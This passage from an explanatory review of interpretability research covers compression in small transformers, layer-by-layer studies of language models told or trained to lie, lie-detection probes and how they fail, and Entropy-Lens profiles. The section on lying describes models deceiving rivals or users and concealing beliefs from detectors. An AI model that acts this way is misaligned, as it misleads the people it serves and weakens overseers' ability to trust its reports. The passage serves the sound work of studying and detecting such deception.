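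Keysers and colleagues measured how new the combinations are. Let $p_k$ be the weighted frequency of combination $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ its weighted frequency in the test set. The *compound divergence* is

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^{0.1}\,q_k^{0.9}.$$

Compound divergence is 0 when the two sets contain the same combinations equally often and 1 when they share none. Because the exponent on $p_k$ is small, whether a combination occurs in training at all affects the divergence more than how often it occurs. An algorithm then divided the questions to maximize this divergence while keeping the individual rules about equally common in both sets. Conklin and Smith used the MCD2 division, which has about 96,000 training questions and a compound divergence of 0.713, the highest among the three divisions that Keysers and colleagues published.

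These divisions are very hard for models trained from scratch. In the original experiments, a transformer answered 98.5 per cent of questions correctly when the data was divided randomly, but only 17.9 per cent on average over the three MCD divisions. On the first MCD division, its most common error was to leave out part of the question, such as the adjective "female" in a request for a female film producer.

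### Fast learning, then slow reorganisation

Conklin and Smith divide training into two phases, which they describe for the 128-dimension model on CFQ. In the first phase, training accuracy reaches its ceiling by about step 1,000, where a step is one update of the weights. Between steps 100 and 1,000, regularity and disentanglement rise for tokens and parts of speech, as the encoder starts to place different words, and different kinds of word, in different regions. Both measures fall for bigrams over the same steps.

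In the second phase, which lasts for the rest of training, the vectors slowly compress. Bigram regularity rises and token regularity falls, because the vectors for one token separate into clusters according to the neighbouring token. The model starts to succeed on the test set only about 10,000 steps after mastering the training data, around when bigram regularity and disentanglement increase.

The next table shows the final values for the 128-dimension model, averaged over ten runs.

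| | SLOG: part of speech | SLOG: token | SLOG: bigram | CFQ: part of speech | CFQ: token | CFQ: bigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Variation | 0.920 | 0.850 | 0.754 | 0.936 | 0.900 | 0.837 |
| Regularity | 0.036 | 0.107 | 0.097 | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.063 |
| Disentanglement | 0.148 | 0.353 | 0.373 | 0.071 | 0.196 | 0.241 |

These models compress very little. Information ends at about 0.95 and cannot exceed 1, so it falls by at most about 5 per cent of the maximum. The vectors still spread almost evenly over each dimension.

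The models also generalise poorly. Their final test accuracy was 27.8 per cent on SLOG and 7.6 per cent on CFQ. The SLOG result is below the 40.6 per cent that Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023) report in *SLOG* for transformers, including pretrained ones, and the 70.8 per cent they report for a parser designed around sentence structure. The CFQ result is low but not strange. The three models that Keysers and colleagues tested scored between 29 and 37 per cent on the first MCD division, so the transformer's average of 17.9 per cent across the three divisions implies only about 8 to 12 per cent on the other two. Even so, after the rise in accuracy described as "generalisation" in the second phase, the model still gets more than nine in ten CFQ questions wrong.

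The published bigram regularity values do not follow the formula, information minus bigram variation, which would give 0.203 for SLOG and 0.116 for CFQ, about twice the values in the table. They instead match *token* variation minus bigram variation, and so appear to measure how much information the neighbouring token adds about a vector once the token itself is known. This is a reasonable measure of context and fits Conklin and Smith's interpretation, but unlike token regularity, it is a conditional quantity.

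### Does training favour structured representations?

Conklin and Smith trained the 128-dimension model 100 times on SLOG to see whether runs with more structure had a lower loss. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares the rank order of two quantities and ranges from −1 to 1. A negative value means that runs with more of some property tend to have a lower loss at the same step.

From step 100 to step 200, all four token measures correlated negatively with the loss. From then until about step 600, runs with higher token regularity and disentanglement still had lower loss, and from step 280 runs with less variation did too. The strongest correlations were −0.71 for the disentanglement of parts of speech and −0.58 for the disentanglement of tokens. The correlations disappeared after about step 600.

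With 100 runs and $p < 0.001$, these correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. Conklin and Smith suggest that the training objective selects for structure, but a simpler possible explanation is that some runs learn faster than others. At step 300, a fast run would have both a lower loss and more organised vectors, even if the organisation did nothing to reduce the loss. To separate these explanations, one could compare runs at the same loss, or change the structure directly and see whether the loss changes.

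The absence of later correlations is also hard to interpret, because little difference in loss remains for any measure to predict once nearly every run has reached the floor.

Conklin and Smith attribute the second phase to the random updates late in training, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby did, although Saxe and colleagues had found compression without them. Tightly clustered vectors should withstand these disturbances better. Conklin and Smith did not vary the training noise or add noise to the vectors, so robustness to noise is their interpretation of the lower entropy.

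### Larger models and Morse code

The models with 256 dimensions compressed more than the smaller ones and did better on both test sets. Their representations of tokens and parts of speech overlapped more, but their representations of bigrams were easier to tell apart.

Conklin and Smith use Morse code to explain why larger models have lower entropy per dimension, even though smaller models have less room and might be expected to economise more. A single symbol can distinguish 26 letters only if the alphabet has at least 26 symbols. Five symbols in a row can do it with an alphabet of two, because $2^5 = 32$. The message is longer, but at each position the operator only has to distinguish a dot from a dash, which is easier on a noisy line. Similarly, a vector with more dimensions can use fewer distinct values in each one, which lowers the entropy per dimension.

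A larger model can store fewer bits in each dimension without holding less information overall, because it has more dimensions. For example, 64 dimensions with 3 bits each would total 192 bits, while 256 dimensions with 2 bits each would total 512 bits. These totals are upper limits, because different dimensions can hold some of the same information.

Lower entropy does not necessarily mean a smaller alphabet, however, because the bins run from the lowest value to the highest, so a single extreme value can change the estimate. For example, if a dimension's values are spread evenly from 0 to 4 over four bins, the entropy is 2 bits. If one vector out of thousands then moves to 16, each bin becomes four times as wide, nearly all the other vectors fall into the first bin, and the entropy drops almost to 0, even though those vectors have not changed. Recomputing the entropy with bins that ignore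 the most extreme values would show whether outliers contribute to the difference between model sizes.

### Ten runs and many possible correlations

The paper's most ambitious claim is that the measures can predict which models will generalise best. The evidence comes from the ten runs of the 128-dimension model on CFQ. At the last step, runs with higher bigram disentanglement had higher test accuracy ($r = 0.65$, $p = 0.04$), as did runs with higher bigram regularity ($r = 0.61$, $p = 0.06$). The paper offers a plausible explanation, which is that the test questions put familiar words in new contexts, so the decoder may perform better if the encoder separates contexts cleanly.

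Ten runs are too few to establish this. By the usual approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.03 to 0.91 for the first correlation and −0.03 to 0.90 for the second, so the true relationship could be anywhere from almost absent to very strong.

Conklin and Smith also had ten correlations to choose from for one model on one dataset, because information is the same for all three sets of labels and each of the other three measures has three versions. If ten independent quantities had no relation to accuracy, there would still be a 40 per cent chance that at least one reached $p < 0.05$. These ten are not independent, so the exact figure would differ. Conklin and Smith state that they report the values with the clearest effect on performance, and a p-value of 0.04 is much weaker evidence after such a selection. A standard correction for ten tests would require $p < 0.005$.

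The difference to be predicted is also small. The published confidence interval for accuracy, 7.6 ± 0.4 per cent, implies that individual runs typically differed from the average by about 0.6 percentage points. At best, the measures distinguish between models with similarly low accuracy. The larger models had both more distinct bigrams and better accuracy, which also suggests a link between the two, but larger models differ in many other ways. A convincing test would be to choose one measure in advance and use it to rank new runs.

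### What the estimator leaves out

Examining one dimension at a time misses information found only in combinations of dimensions. Suppose the vectors for "film" are (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often, and those for "director" are (0, 1) and (1, 0). In each dimension, both words are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Regularity and disentanglement are therefore both 0, although the two dimensions together always identify the word. Conklin (2025) acknowledges this limitation in his doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings*. The limitation also makes the low regularity values hard to interpret, because a token regularity of 0.053 in the average dimension is compatible with 128 dimensions that jointly identify every token.

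The estimator is unaffected by stretching or shifting an axis, because the bins stretch or shift with it, but rotation can change the result, so the paper's claim that the estimator is invariant to linear transformations is wrong. Consider four equally common vectors, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with three bins per dimension. Each dimension takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each dimension takes only two values, about −0.7 and 0.7, and its entropy is 1 bit. The distances between the vectors have not changed, and the next weight matrix could undo the rotation. A fall in dimension-wise entropy may therefore mean that clusters have formed, or only that existing clusters have lined up differently with the axes.

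Conklin and Smith describe regularity as mutual information for each dimension, but regularity weights every label equally, while mutual information weights each label by its frequency.

Suppose "film" occurs 36 times, always in bin 1, and "director" occurs four times, once in each of four bins. The entropy of all 40 vectors is 0.50 bits, while the entropy is 0 bits for "film" and 2 bits for "director". Weighting each word's entropy by its frequency gives a mutual information of $0.50 - 0.1\times2 = 0.30$ bits. The unweighted formula gives $0.50 - 1 = -0.50$ bits, which is impossible because mutual information cannot be negative.

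Rare labels more often cause the opposite error. A bigram that occurs only once occupies one bin in every dimension, so its estimated entropy is 0, however much its vector would vary in other sentences. The Miller–Madow correction adds nothing when only one bin is occupied. Such bigrams therefore look perfectly regular, and the unweighted average counts each of them as much as a bigram that occurs thousands of times. This has little effect on comparisons between runs on the same data, because the same bigrams are rare in every run, but it makes comparisons between tokens and bigrams less reliable, because bigrams are rarer.

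Conklin later redefined disentanglement to weight each label by its frequency. Before rescaling, the new formula equals standard mutual information. The thesis still uses the unweighted average to measure regularity.

### From three layers to large language models

The small models learn one task from sentences generated by a fixed grammar, whereas large language models predict words in ordinary text. The small models also reach their best possible training accuracy early, which large language models do not, and their loss then hardly changes for a long period. Because the models are small, researchers can train 100 copies and measure them from the first steps, but they still have to check whether the same phases occur in other models.

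Conklin checked this in the thesis with a different estimator, soft entropy. It rescales every vector to length 1, which discards the vector's original length, and compares it with a set of random directions, usually 50. A softmax turns the similarities into a probability for each direction. The method then averages these probabilities over all vectors and takes the entropy of the result. Because soft entropy uses whole vectors, it can detect clusters that overlap in every single dimension, and rotating the vectors does not change its expected value.

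Five copies of BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, went through a similar sequence to the small transformers. Tokens first separated, then overlapped more as bigrams and trigrams (groups of three tokens) became more distinct. Overall entropy showed no trend towards compression. Five copies of Pythia with 410 million parameters, which predict the next word, did compress late in training. Conklin suggests that the difference may come from the models' designs or objectives, or from too little training for BERT. These results therefore support the shift from single words to context as a general pattern more strongly than they support compression.

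The effect of size is also less simple in large models. Conklin compared Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, estimating entropy in blocks of 32 dimensions so that models of different widths were comparable. The largest models began to compress more, but even the 12-billion-parameter model only returned to about the same entropy as the smallest. Results from three small widths would not have predicted this. A 2026 study has since compared compression across many more pretrained models. The finding about context generalised better. Bigrams and trigrams were more distinct in larger Pythia models. In BERT models whose width and depth varied separately, greater width made bigrams and trigrams more distinct, but greater depth had no clear effect.

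The thesis repeats its test of whether structure predicts performance, using 25 copies of BERT that differ only in their random seeds. Conklin measured their vectors on 10 million sentences of web text after pretraining, then compared the results with their accuracy after further training on specific tasks. On QNLI, which asks whether one text follows from another, accuracy was higher for models that devoted a larger share of their entropy to bigrams and trigrams ($r = 0.41$, $p < 0.001$). On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, accuracy was higher for models that devoted a larger share to single tokens ($r = 0.25$, $p = 0.005$), which makes sense because individual words often reveal a sentence's tone.

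These p-values are too small because they correspond to 125 independent models, when there were only 25. Each of the 25 had five versions with further training, and those five share a single set of measurements from pretraining. With 25 independent models, the same correlations would have p-values of about 0.04 and 0.23. The QNLI result is somewhat better evidence than the ten small transformers provide, because it involves more models and measures structure on text unrelated to the task. It is still one of many correlations in the thesis, which covers several measures and other tasks from the same benchmark.

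## Lying and truth-telling compared in the same model

Conklin and Smith compared separately trained copies of a model. Dombrowski and Corlouer used a single model, told it either to tell the truth or to lie, and measured the predictions from its layers in each case.

Dombrowski and Corlouer drew on research on people. Lying lengthens their response times and activates brain regions linked to executive function, which suggests it takes more mental effort than telling the truth. A transformer can't take longer over a difficult token, because it performs the same number of operations whether it lies or not. Dombrowski and Corlouer therefore examined how many layers pass before the model settles on its answer.

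### Measuring a lie at one token

Their working definition counts a wrong answer as a lie if and only if the model can give the correct answer when told to be truthful. This separates lies from ignorance but does not require an intention to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses nearly the same rule for instructed lies in Liars' Bench, a dataset for testing lie detectors.

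The experiment has four steps:

1. Take a statement that stops just before the answer, and add an instruction to tell the truth or to lie.
2. Let the model complete the statement under each instruction. Keep the statement only if the model gives a true completion under the first and a false one under the second.
3. Record the residual stream after every layer at the last input token, such as the "is" that comes just before "Paris" or "Rome".
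4. Apply the logit lens to obtain a prediction from each layer.

Each remaining statement serves as its own comparison. Let $p_\ell$ be the prediction of layer $\ell$, $L$ the last layer, and $t^*$ the token that the model finally predicts. The three measures are the probability $p_\ell(t^*)$, the entropy $H(p_\ell)$ and the KL divergence

$$D_{KL}(p_L\,\|\,p_\ell).$$

The final prediction comes first in the divergence, as in the earlier four-token example.

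These measures cover a single token, so they are useful for studying lying only if that token reveals whether the answer is true. If a completion starts with "the", they provide almost no information about lying. They also depend on how text splits into tokens. "New York", "New Delhi" and "New Orleans" can all start with the same token, so a model that is undecided between them may still have low entropy. Dombrowski and Corlouer acknowledge that their results can change with the tokens even when the content of the answer stays the same.

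### Truths settle in earlier layers

The main results come from zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on the Statements1000 dataset. When the model told the truth, the probability of the token it finally predicted rose in earlier layers and reached a higher level than when it lied. Entropy was also lower from the middle layers onwards. The KL divergence from the final prediction started higher for truths than for lies, but fell earlier and faster.

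The contrast between lying and truth-telling was stronger on a dataset about cities and much weaker on FreebaseStatements, which Dombrowski and Corlouer adapted from a collection of trivia questions. The model gave true completions much less often there, and they suggest that it was less certain of the truth. If so, true answers the model is unsure of can look much like lies.

The pattern was qualitatively the same in two Llama chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and with other wordings of the instructions. It also appeared with the tuned lens, so it is less likely to be an artefact of the logit lens decoding intermediate layers poorly. However, the tuned lens can bias the timing, because if the output in its training data is mostly true, it may detect an upcoming true answer sooner than an upcoming lie.

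Dombrowski and Corlouer call the analysis exploratory. They compared medians and quartiles and ran no hypothesis tests. Every statement appears under both instructions, so tests would have been easy to add, but a small p-value would only have confirmed that the two conditions differ, not why.

### One true answer and many false ones

The question "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" has one true answer and many false ones. If a truthful model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest evenly among nine other cities, the entropy is 0.79 bits. If the same model, when lying, divides its probability evenly among ten false cities, the entropy is $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, even though the example doesn't assume that lying is harder. The probability of the token the model finally predicts also differs, at 0.9 for the truth and 0.1 for the lie.

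The number of possible answers can explain why the KL divergence starts higher for truths than for lies. If an early layer spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the divergence is $\log_2 32{,}000$ minus the entropy of the final prediction. This gives 14.2 bits for the truth and 11.6 bits for the lie.

Dombrowski and Corlouer think that most of the effect comes from there being many more ways to lie than to tell the truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) builds the same asymmetry into a formal model of text, where each subject has one fixed attribute in truthful texts and a random one in untruthful texts. With ten attributes and equal numbers of both kinds of text, a reader who knows whether a text is truthful has 0 bits of uncertainty about the next attribute in truthful texts and 3.32 bits in untruthful ones, or 1.66 bits on average.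 A reader who ignores the difference has 2.42 bits. The higher entropy of falsehood in this model comes from the text itself, not from the effort of lying.

The slower convergence of lies is harder to explain in this way. Suppose that at some middle layer, each candidate answer is 1,000 times as likely as any non-candidate token in the vocabulary of 32,000. The true city, as the only candidate, would have a probability of 3 per cent, while ten false cities would have 24 per cent between them. If the final prediction puts all its probability on the candidates, split evenly in the case of the lie, its divergence from the middle layer's prediction is 5.0 bits for the truth and 2.1 bits for the lie. Lies should therefore converge sooner if candidates gain probability at the same pace in both conditions, but Dombrowski and Corlouer observed the opposite.

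Something else may therefore delay the lie. The model might promote the true answer first and then shift to the false one, which would be a real difference between lying and truth-telling. Or the question might be more strongly associated with the true city than with any false one, which would delay any unusual answer, honest or not.

Asking the model to answer truthfully questions that have many right answers would help to separate these explanations. The simplest kind is "Name a city in France". A closer match to the lying task is "Name a city that the Eiffel Tower is not in", because any city that would serve as a lie about the tower's location is an honest answer here. If the entropy and timing of the honest answers matched those of the lies, the 2024 result would be about avoiding the obvious answer rather than dishonesty. Dombrowski and Corlouer do not report such a control, and I know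 of no later study that ran one.

Another possible control is to use questions with only two possible answers. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) comes closest to this, with models required to answer "True" or "False". Probes could predict the answer from the middle layers whether or not the instruction was deceptive, with accuracy peaking around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. This suggests that lying causes no great delay when there is only one possible lie. But a model that lies consistently always gives the opposite of the true answer, so a probe fitted only to lies could succeed by detecting the truth and reversing it, before the model has done anything to prepare the lie.

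### Where models prepare a lie

Other researchers had already looked for the parts of a model that make it lie when instructed to. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) used three separate methods to identify five layers of Llama-2-70b-chat that mattered for lying. It intervened successfully on only 46 attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, combined such interventions with the logit lens. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about the capital of Australia and read the layer predictions at every token, including the formatting tokens that chat models place between the question and the answer. At the question mark, late layers predicted the correct answer, "Canberra", with an entropy of about 2. Two tokens later, their predictions varied among several false cities, with an entropy of about 6, and the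 model then answered "Melbourne".

This is a single example, but it fits the idea that the model finds the truth first and then has many possible lies to choose from. It also shows that the 2024 design, which reads only the last input token, misses whatever the model works out earlier. Rehearsal alone is not a sign of lying, because Huan and colleagues saw the model rehearse true answers too.

The interventions provide stronger evidence. Setting the output of the perceptrons at the formatting tokens to zero, a few layers at a time, made the model much worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. The effect was concentrated in layers 1 to 15. The same intervention mattered much less when the model was answering truthfully. Silencing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to its rate of honest mistakes.

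Instructed lying therefore depends on processing that a direct answer does not need. Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the formatting tokens specifically for lying, which goes further than their evidence. In their main comparison, the truthful prompts only ask the question, while the lying prompts also contain an instruction that overrides the obvious answer. A request that overrides the obvious answer without calling for a lie, such as asking for a city that is *not* the capital, might depend on the same layers and heads.

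A model that lies can still carry the truth in a form that a simple probe can read. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which the prompt states a secret digit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards learned to lie to the rival every time. A linear probe trained to read the digit from conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked a 0 above a 1 almost every time.

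With an ally, the true digit is also the answer that the game requires, so the probe could have learned either. With a rival the two are opposites, so a probe that follows the required answer would rank the digits in reverse even if the model had not hidden or erased the truth. When Jayabahu fitted a probe to both kinds of conversation, its AUC was 1.000.

The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including correctly labelled lies, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two meanings. The digit was still recoverable, but the probe may only have found a copy of what the prompt said. In versions where the model had to infer the digit, no model lied reliably. Jayabahu also found that a model's confidence in its answer does not predict when a probe will reverse.

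### From a difference to a detector

A difference between medians does not show that anyone could recognise a single lie. High entropy has other causes, and *TriLens* (2026) uses the same layer-by-layer entropy to look for hallucinations, which are errors made without trying to deceive. The lie-detection studies below show how often a promising signal fails outside the setting in which researchers found it, but they test other signals, so they do not establish how well Dombrowski and Corlouer's measures would perform.

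*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi et al., 2024) describes an early lie detector that works without access to the model's internals. The method is to ask the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and give the answers to a simple classifier. The classifier was trained only on lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell, but it also worked on other models and on lies that flatter the user.

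Lies that nobody asks for are the more important test, because the 2024 experiment covered only lies told on direct instruction. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies one natural source, Chinese models that give false answers on censored topics. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) examined five settings, including one in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 picks the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because the user seems to intend harm. Asking the model whether its own statement was true separated lies from honest statements with an average AUC of 0.82. The best method, which asked a version of the model with extra honesty training, reached 0.88. Probes of the model's internal vectors did worse than these methods.

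Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) pointed out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say something false may not be a valid test case for lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat it without any belief, and neither is lying. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the belief that their answers deny. One reasons that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates her words into French, but denies knowing her gender when she asks.

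The next table compares three detectors on these models and on ordinary models that lie because of a prompt. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. All values are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
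| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe after asking "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the probe on the answer has a balanced accuracy close to chance but an AUC of 0.75. It still ranks many lies above honest answers, but the threshold that Cooney and colleagues set on ordinary text is in the wrong place. The threshold also affected an earlier result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who introduced this type of probe in 2025, reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of lies with 1 per cent false alarms. That figure fell to 73.2 per cent when Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how the released code set the threshold.

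A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. This detector had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Probes can also learn to detect something other than lying. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions often flag harmless fiction and role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause with tests that set truth against another property. In one test, the model must answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows the instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below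 chance, which suggests that they had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions.

In another of their tests, the prompt contains examples of wrong answers that a scoring rule rewards, which makes a false answer more likely than the true one. A lie could then be a confident prediction with low entropy, which might look truthful by Dombrowski and Corlouer's measures. Several probes that had done well on other tests did poorly on this one.

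von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so that truth no longer went together with obedience or likelihood. It scored a perfect 1.000 on these tests, as it should, since they had designed its training data to remove those very confusions. More impressively, it reached 0.976 on answers from characters such as a flat-earther, when true and false answers followed the same prompt. The earlier probe that asks "Did you lie?" scored 0.328 there.

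*Telling FIBS* (2026) also reports that probes trained on more varied data were highly effective at detecting models that lie about a hidden goal. The setting comes from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done poorly. The earlier failures may therefore be due more to narrow training examples than to a lack of information inside the models.

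## Entropy profiles of released models, and the effect of skipping layers

Dombrowski and Corlouer used the entropy of layer predictions to compare two instructions. Ali and colleagues used the same quantity to compare model families, tasks and kinds of output. Their method, Entropy-Lens, works on released models and needs no further training. They also removed the layers that changed the entropy most, to see whether the models could still answer questions.

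### From layer predictions to a profile

For each token a model generates, the method applies the logit lens after every layer and computes the entropy $H_\ell$ of each layer's prediction. The token's entropy profile is the sequence $(H_1, H_2, \dots, H_L)$.

In a model with 28 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 28 numbers replace about 3.6 million probabilities. The method then joins the profiles of all the generated tokens into one aggregated profile. To compare families, Ali and colleagues averaged the profiles of 32 tokens. The average can have a shape that no single token's profile has. If entropy drops suddenly at layer 5 for half the tokens and at layer 25 for the rest, the average drops in two smaller steps.

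The method needs the vector after every layer and the model's output step, so nobody can apply it to a model that returns only text. The abstract of the paper's second version, from August 2025, wrongly claimed that the method works without "access to model internals".

### Why entropy suits a vocabulary

Common summaries of a distribution, such as the mean and variance, need numerical outcomes, but tokens have only arbitrary labels. If "cat" is token 10, "dog" is token 20 and each has a probability of 0.5, the mean is 15, which could be the label of "Tuesday". Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so renumbering the vocabulary would change the mean and variance but not the entropy.

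Other quantities share this advantage. **Rényi entropy** is a family of them, with a parameter $\alpha$ that sets how much the likeliest tokens count:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_v p(v)^\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the Rényi entropy becomes ordinary (Shannon) entropy. Near 0 it approaches the logarithm of the number of tokens with nonzero probability, and for very large $\alpha$ it depends only on the probability of the most likely token. For the middle layer of the earlier four-token example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, it is 1.87 bits at $\alpha = 0.5$, 1.75 bits at $\alpha = 1$ and 1.24 bits at $\alpha = 5$.

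Ali and colleagues found that profiles remained informative for values of $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 20, so their results do not depend on the exact weighting in Shannon's formula. Below 0.2, the profiles of different texts were almost identical, because nearly every token in the vocabulary has some small probability and all of them count almost equally. Above 20, the profiles also became hard to tell apart. No Rényi entropy reflects which tokens are likely, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

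### Expansion and pruning

The change in entropy at a layer is

$$\Delta H_\ell = H_\ell - H_{\ell-1}.$$

Ali and colleagues interpret a rise as *expansion*, in which the layer adds candidates for the next token, and a fall as *pruning*, in which it removes some. (Engineers also use "pruning" for deleting parts of a model. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models*, use the entropy of representations to decide which parts to delete.)

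They checked this interpretation in two ways. First, they counted candidates directly, defining them as the most probable tokens that together make up 60 per cent of the probability. These counts had rank correlations with entropy of 0.74 to 0.88. That is strong agreement, but some of it was inevitable because both quantities measure the spread of the same distribution.

Entropy and the number of candidates can also move in opposite directions. Suppose one layer divides its probability evenly among 20 tokens, and the next gives 0.6 to one token and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 others. The entropy rises from 4.32 to 4.96 bits, which counts as expansion, while the number of candidates falls from 12 to 1. Long tails of unlikely tokens are common in language models, so a small rise in entropy is weak evidence that a layer has added serious candidates.

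The second check, the overlap of candidates between layers, is necessary because a layer could raise the entropy by replacing its candidates with a larger, unrelated set. High overlap makes this less likely, but a biased lens could also produce high overlap. Belrose and colleagues showed that the logit lens can systematically favour certain tokens, which would keep appearing among the candidates whatever the text. Comparing the overlap within one text to the overlap between unrelated texts would show how much comes from this bias.

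An entropy profile also misses changes in the top prediction that leave the entropy the same. *LayerSkip* (2024), a paper on making models faster by stopping at an early layer, gives an example from the first 7-billion-parameter Llama. The model's top prediction was "range" as early as layer 7, changed between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range". *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) therefore records each layer's top token and the depth at which the prediction settles, alongside the entropy. It computes entropy over only the 256 most likely tokens, so its values cannot exceed 8 bits and are not comparable with profiles computed over a whole vocabulary.

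Very low entropy is easier to interpret. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that if a layer gives one token a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, for a small $\epsilon$, then

$$H_\ell \le H_b(\epsilon) + \epsilon\log(V-1),$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $H_b(\epsilon)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 128,000 tokens, the limit is 1.13 bits. The reverse also holds, because the largest probability is never below $2^{-H}$ when $H$ is in bits. An entropy under 0.1 bits means that one token has a probability of at least 0.93. It may still be the wrong token.

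### Profiles of twelve models

Ali and colleagues compared 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 100 million and 9 billion parameters. They had each model generate text from a blank prompt, then plotted the entropy profiles using t-SNE, which places similar items close together. Each family formed its own group, regardless of model size.

In the GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell across the layers. In the Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell at the end. Within a family, models of different depths had similar profiles once Ali and colleagues plotted them by relative depth, so that layer 8 of 16 lines up with layer 14 of 28. They suggest that a larger model goes through the same sequence as a smaller one in finer steps.

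The evidence for this is a visual comparison of curves, and the paper's appendix complicates it. In an experiment there with image models, the largest lost entropy earlier and more smoothly than the smaller ones, which led Ali and colleagues to suggest that the pattern may change with size. The appendix also groups "larger LLaMa models" with the GPT models, whose entropy starts high and falls mostly in the last layers. This does not match the main text's description of the Llama family.

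They also tested whether a simple classifier could recognise a model's family. The *k-nearest-neighbours* method gives a new profile the most common label among the $k$ stored profiles closest to it. With $k = 3$, it reached an average F1 score of 0.98 for the model's family and 0.96 for its size, which was divided into four classes. The high score for size is odd if profiles follow family and not size. A likely explanation is that the classifier recognises individual models. Random splits can put profiles from the same model into both the training and test halves, and with only 12 models, recognising the model reveals its family and size. Leaving every profile from one model out of the training data would test whether the classifier can identify the family of a model it hasn't seen.

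Some of the difference between families may come from the logit lens, which Belrose and colleagues found far less reliable on GPT-Neo than on GPT-2. The long plateau in the Llama profiles could mean that the models have not yet narrowed down the next token, or that the lens cannot decode those layers. Recomputing the profiles with the tuned lens would help distinguish these explanations. *LLM Microscope* (2025) uses entropies from both lenses to predict whether a model's answer is correct.

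Vocabulary size also affects entropy profiles because it sets the highest possible entropy, which is about 15.6 bits for GPT-2 (some 50,000 tokens) and 18 bits for Gemma 2 (256,000 tokens). A layer with no information about the next token would therefore have a different entropy in each model. Ali and colleagues rescaled the profiles before classifying them by family, which should remove much of this effect but not the effect of a poorly fitting lens.

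### Recognising the task

The next experiment used very simple stories from a collection called TinyStories. Ali and colleagues asked the models to continue a story, count its words, or name its main idea or subject. They wrote two versions of each instruction. In some prompts the instruction came before the story, in some it came after, and in others the story's words were in random order. Each task had 800 prompts, for a total of 2,400.

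The classifier separated the three tasks with an AUC between 0.948 and 0.984 in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Phi families, so the profiles clearly differ between tasks. This does not show that counting and summarising involve different kinds of computation, because the tasks also differ in their instructions and in the text they produce. An answer to the counting task probably contains a number, while a continuation is ordinary narrative. Scrambling the story controls for its content but not for these two differences.

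With only two wordings per task, the classifier could also have learned to recognise the six sentences. One could check this by training it on the first wording of each instruction and testing it on the second. Controlling for the type of answer would be harder, but one could use tasks that all require a number, such as counting the characters in a story, counting its words or rating its quality from 1 to 10.

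An appendix shows how much each part of the profile contributes in Gemma-2-2B-it.

| Layers used | AUC |
|---|---|
| First | 0.683 |
| Middle | 0.788 |
| Last | 0.768 |
| First, middle and last | 0.861 |
| All | 0.905 |

The score in the last row is lower than the 0.977 for the same model in the main experiment because here the model sampled each word from its predictions instead of always taking the most likely one. The comparison between rows is the strongest evidence that the method adds something. The last layer's entropy is the uncertainty of the model's actual output, and computing it doesn't require a lens. Adding the other layers raised the AUC from 0.768 to 0.905, so the intermediate predictions contain information about the task that the final entropy lacks.

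### Recognising the format

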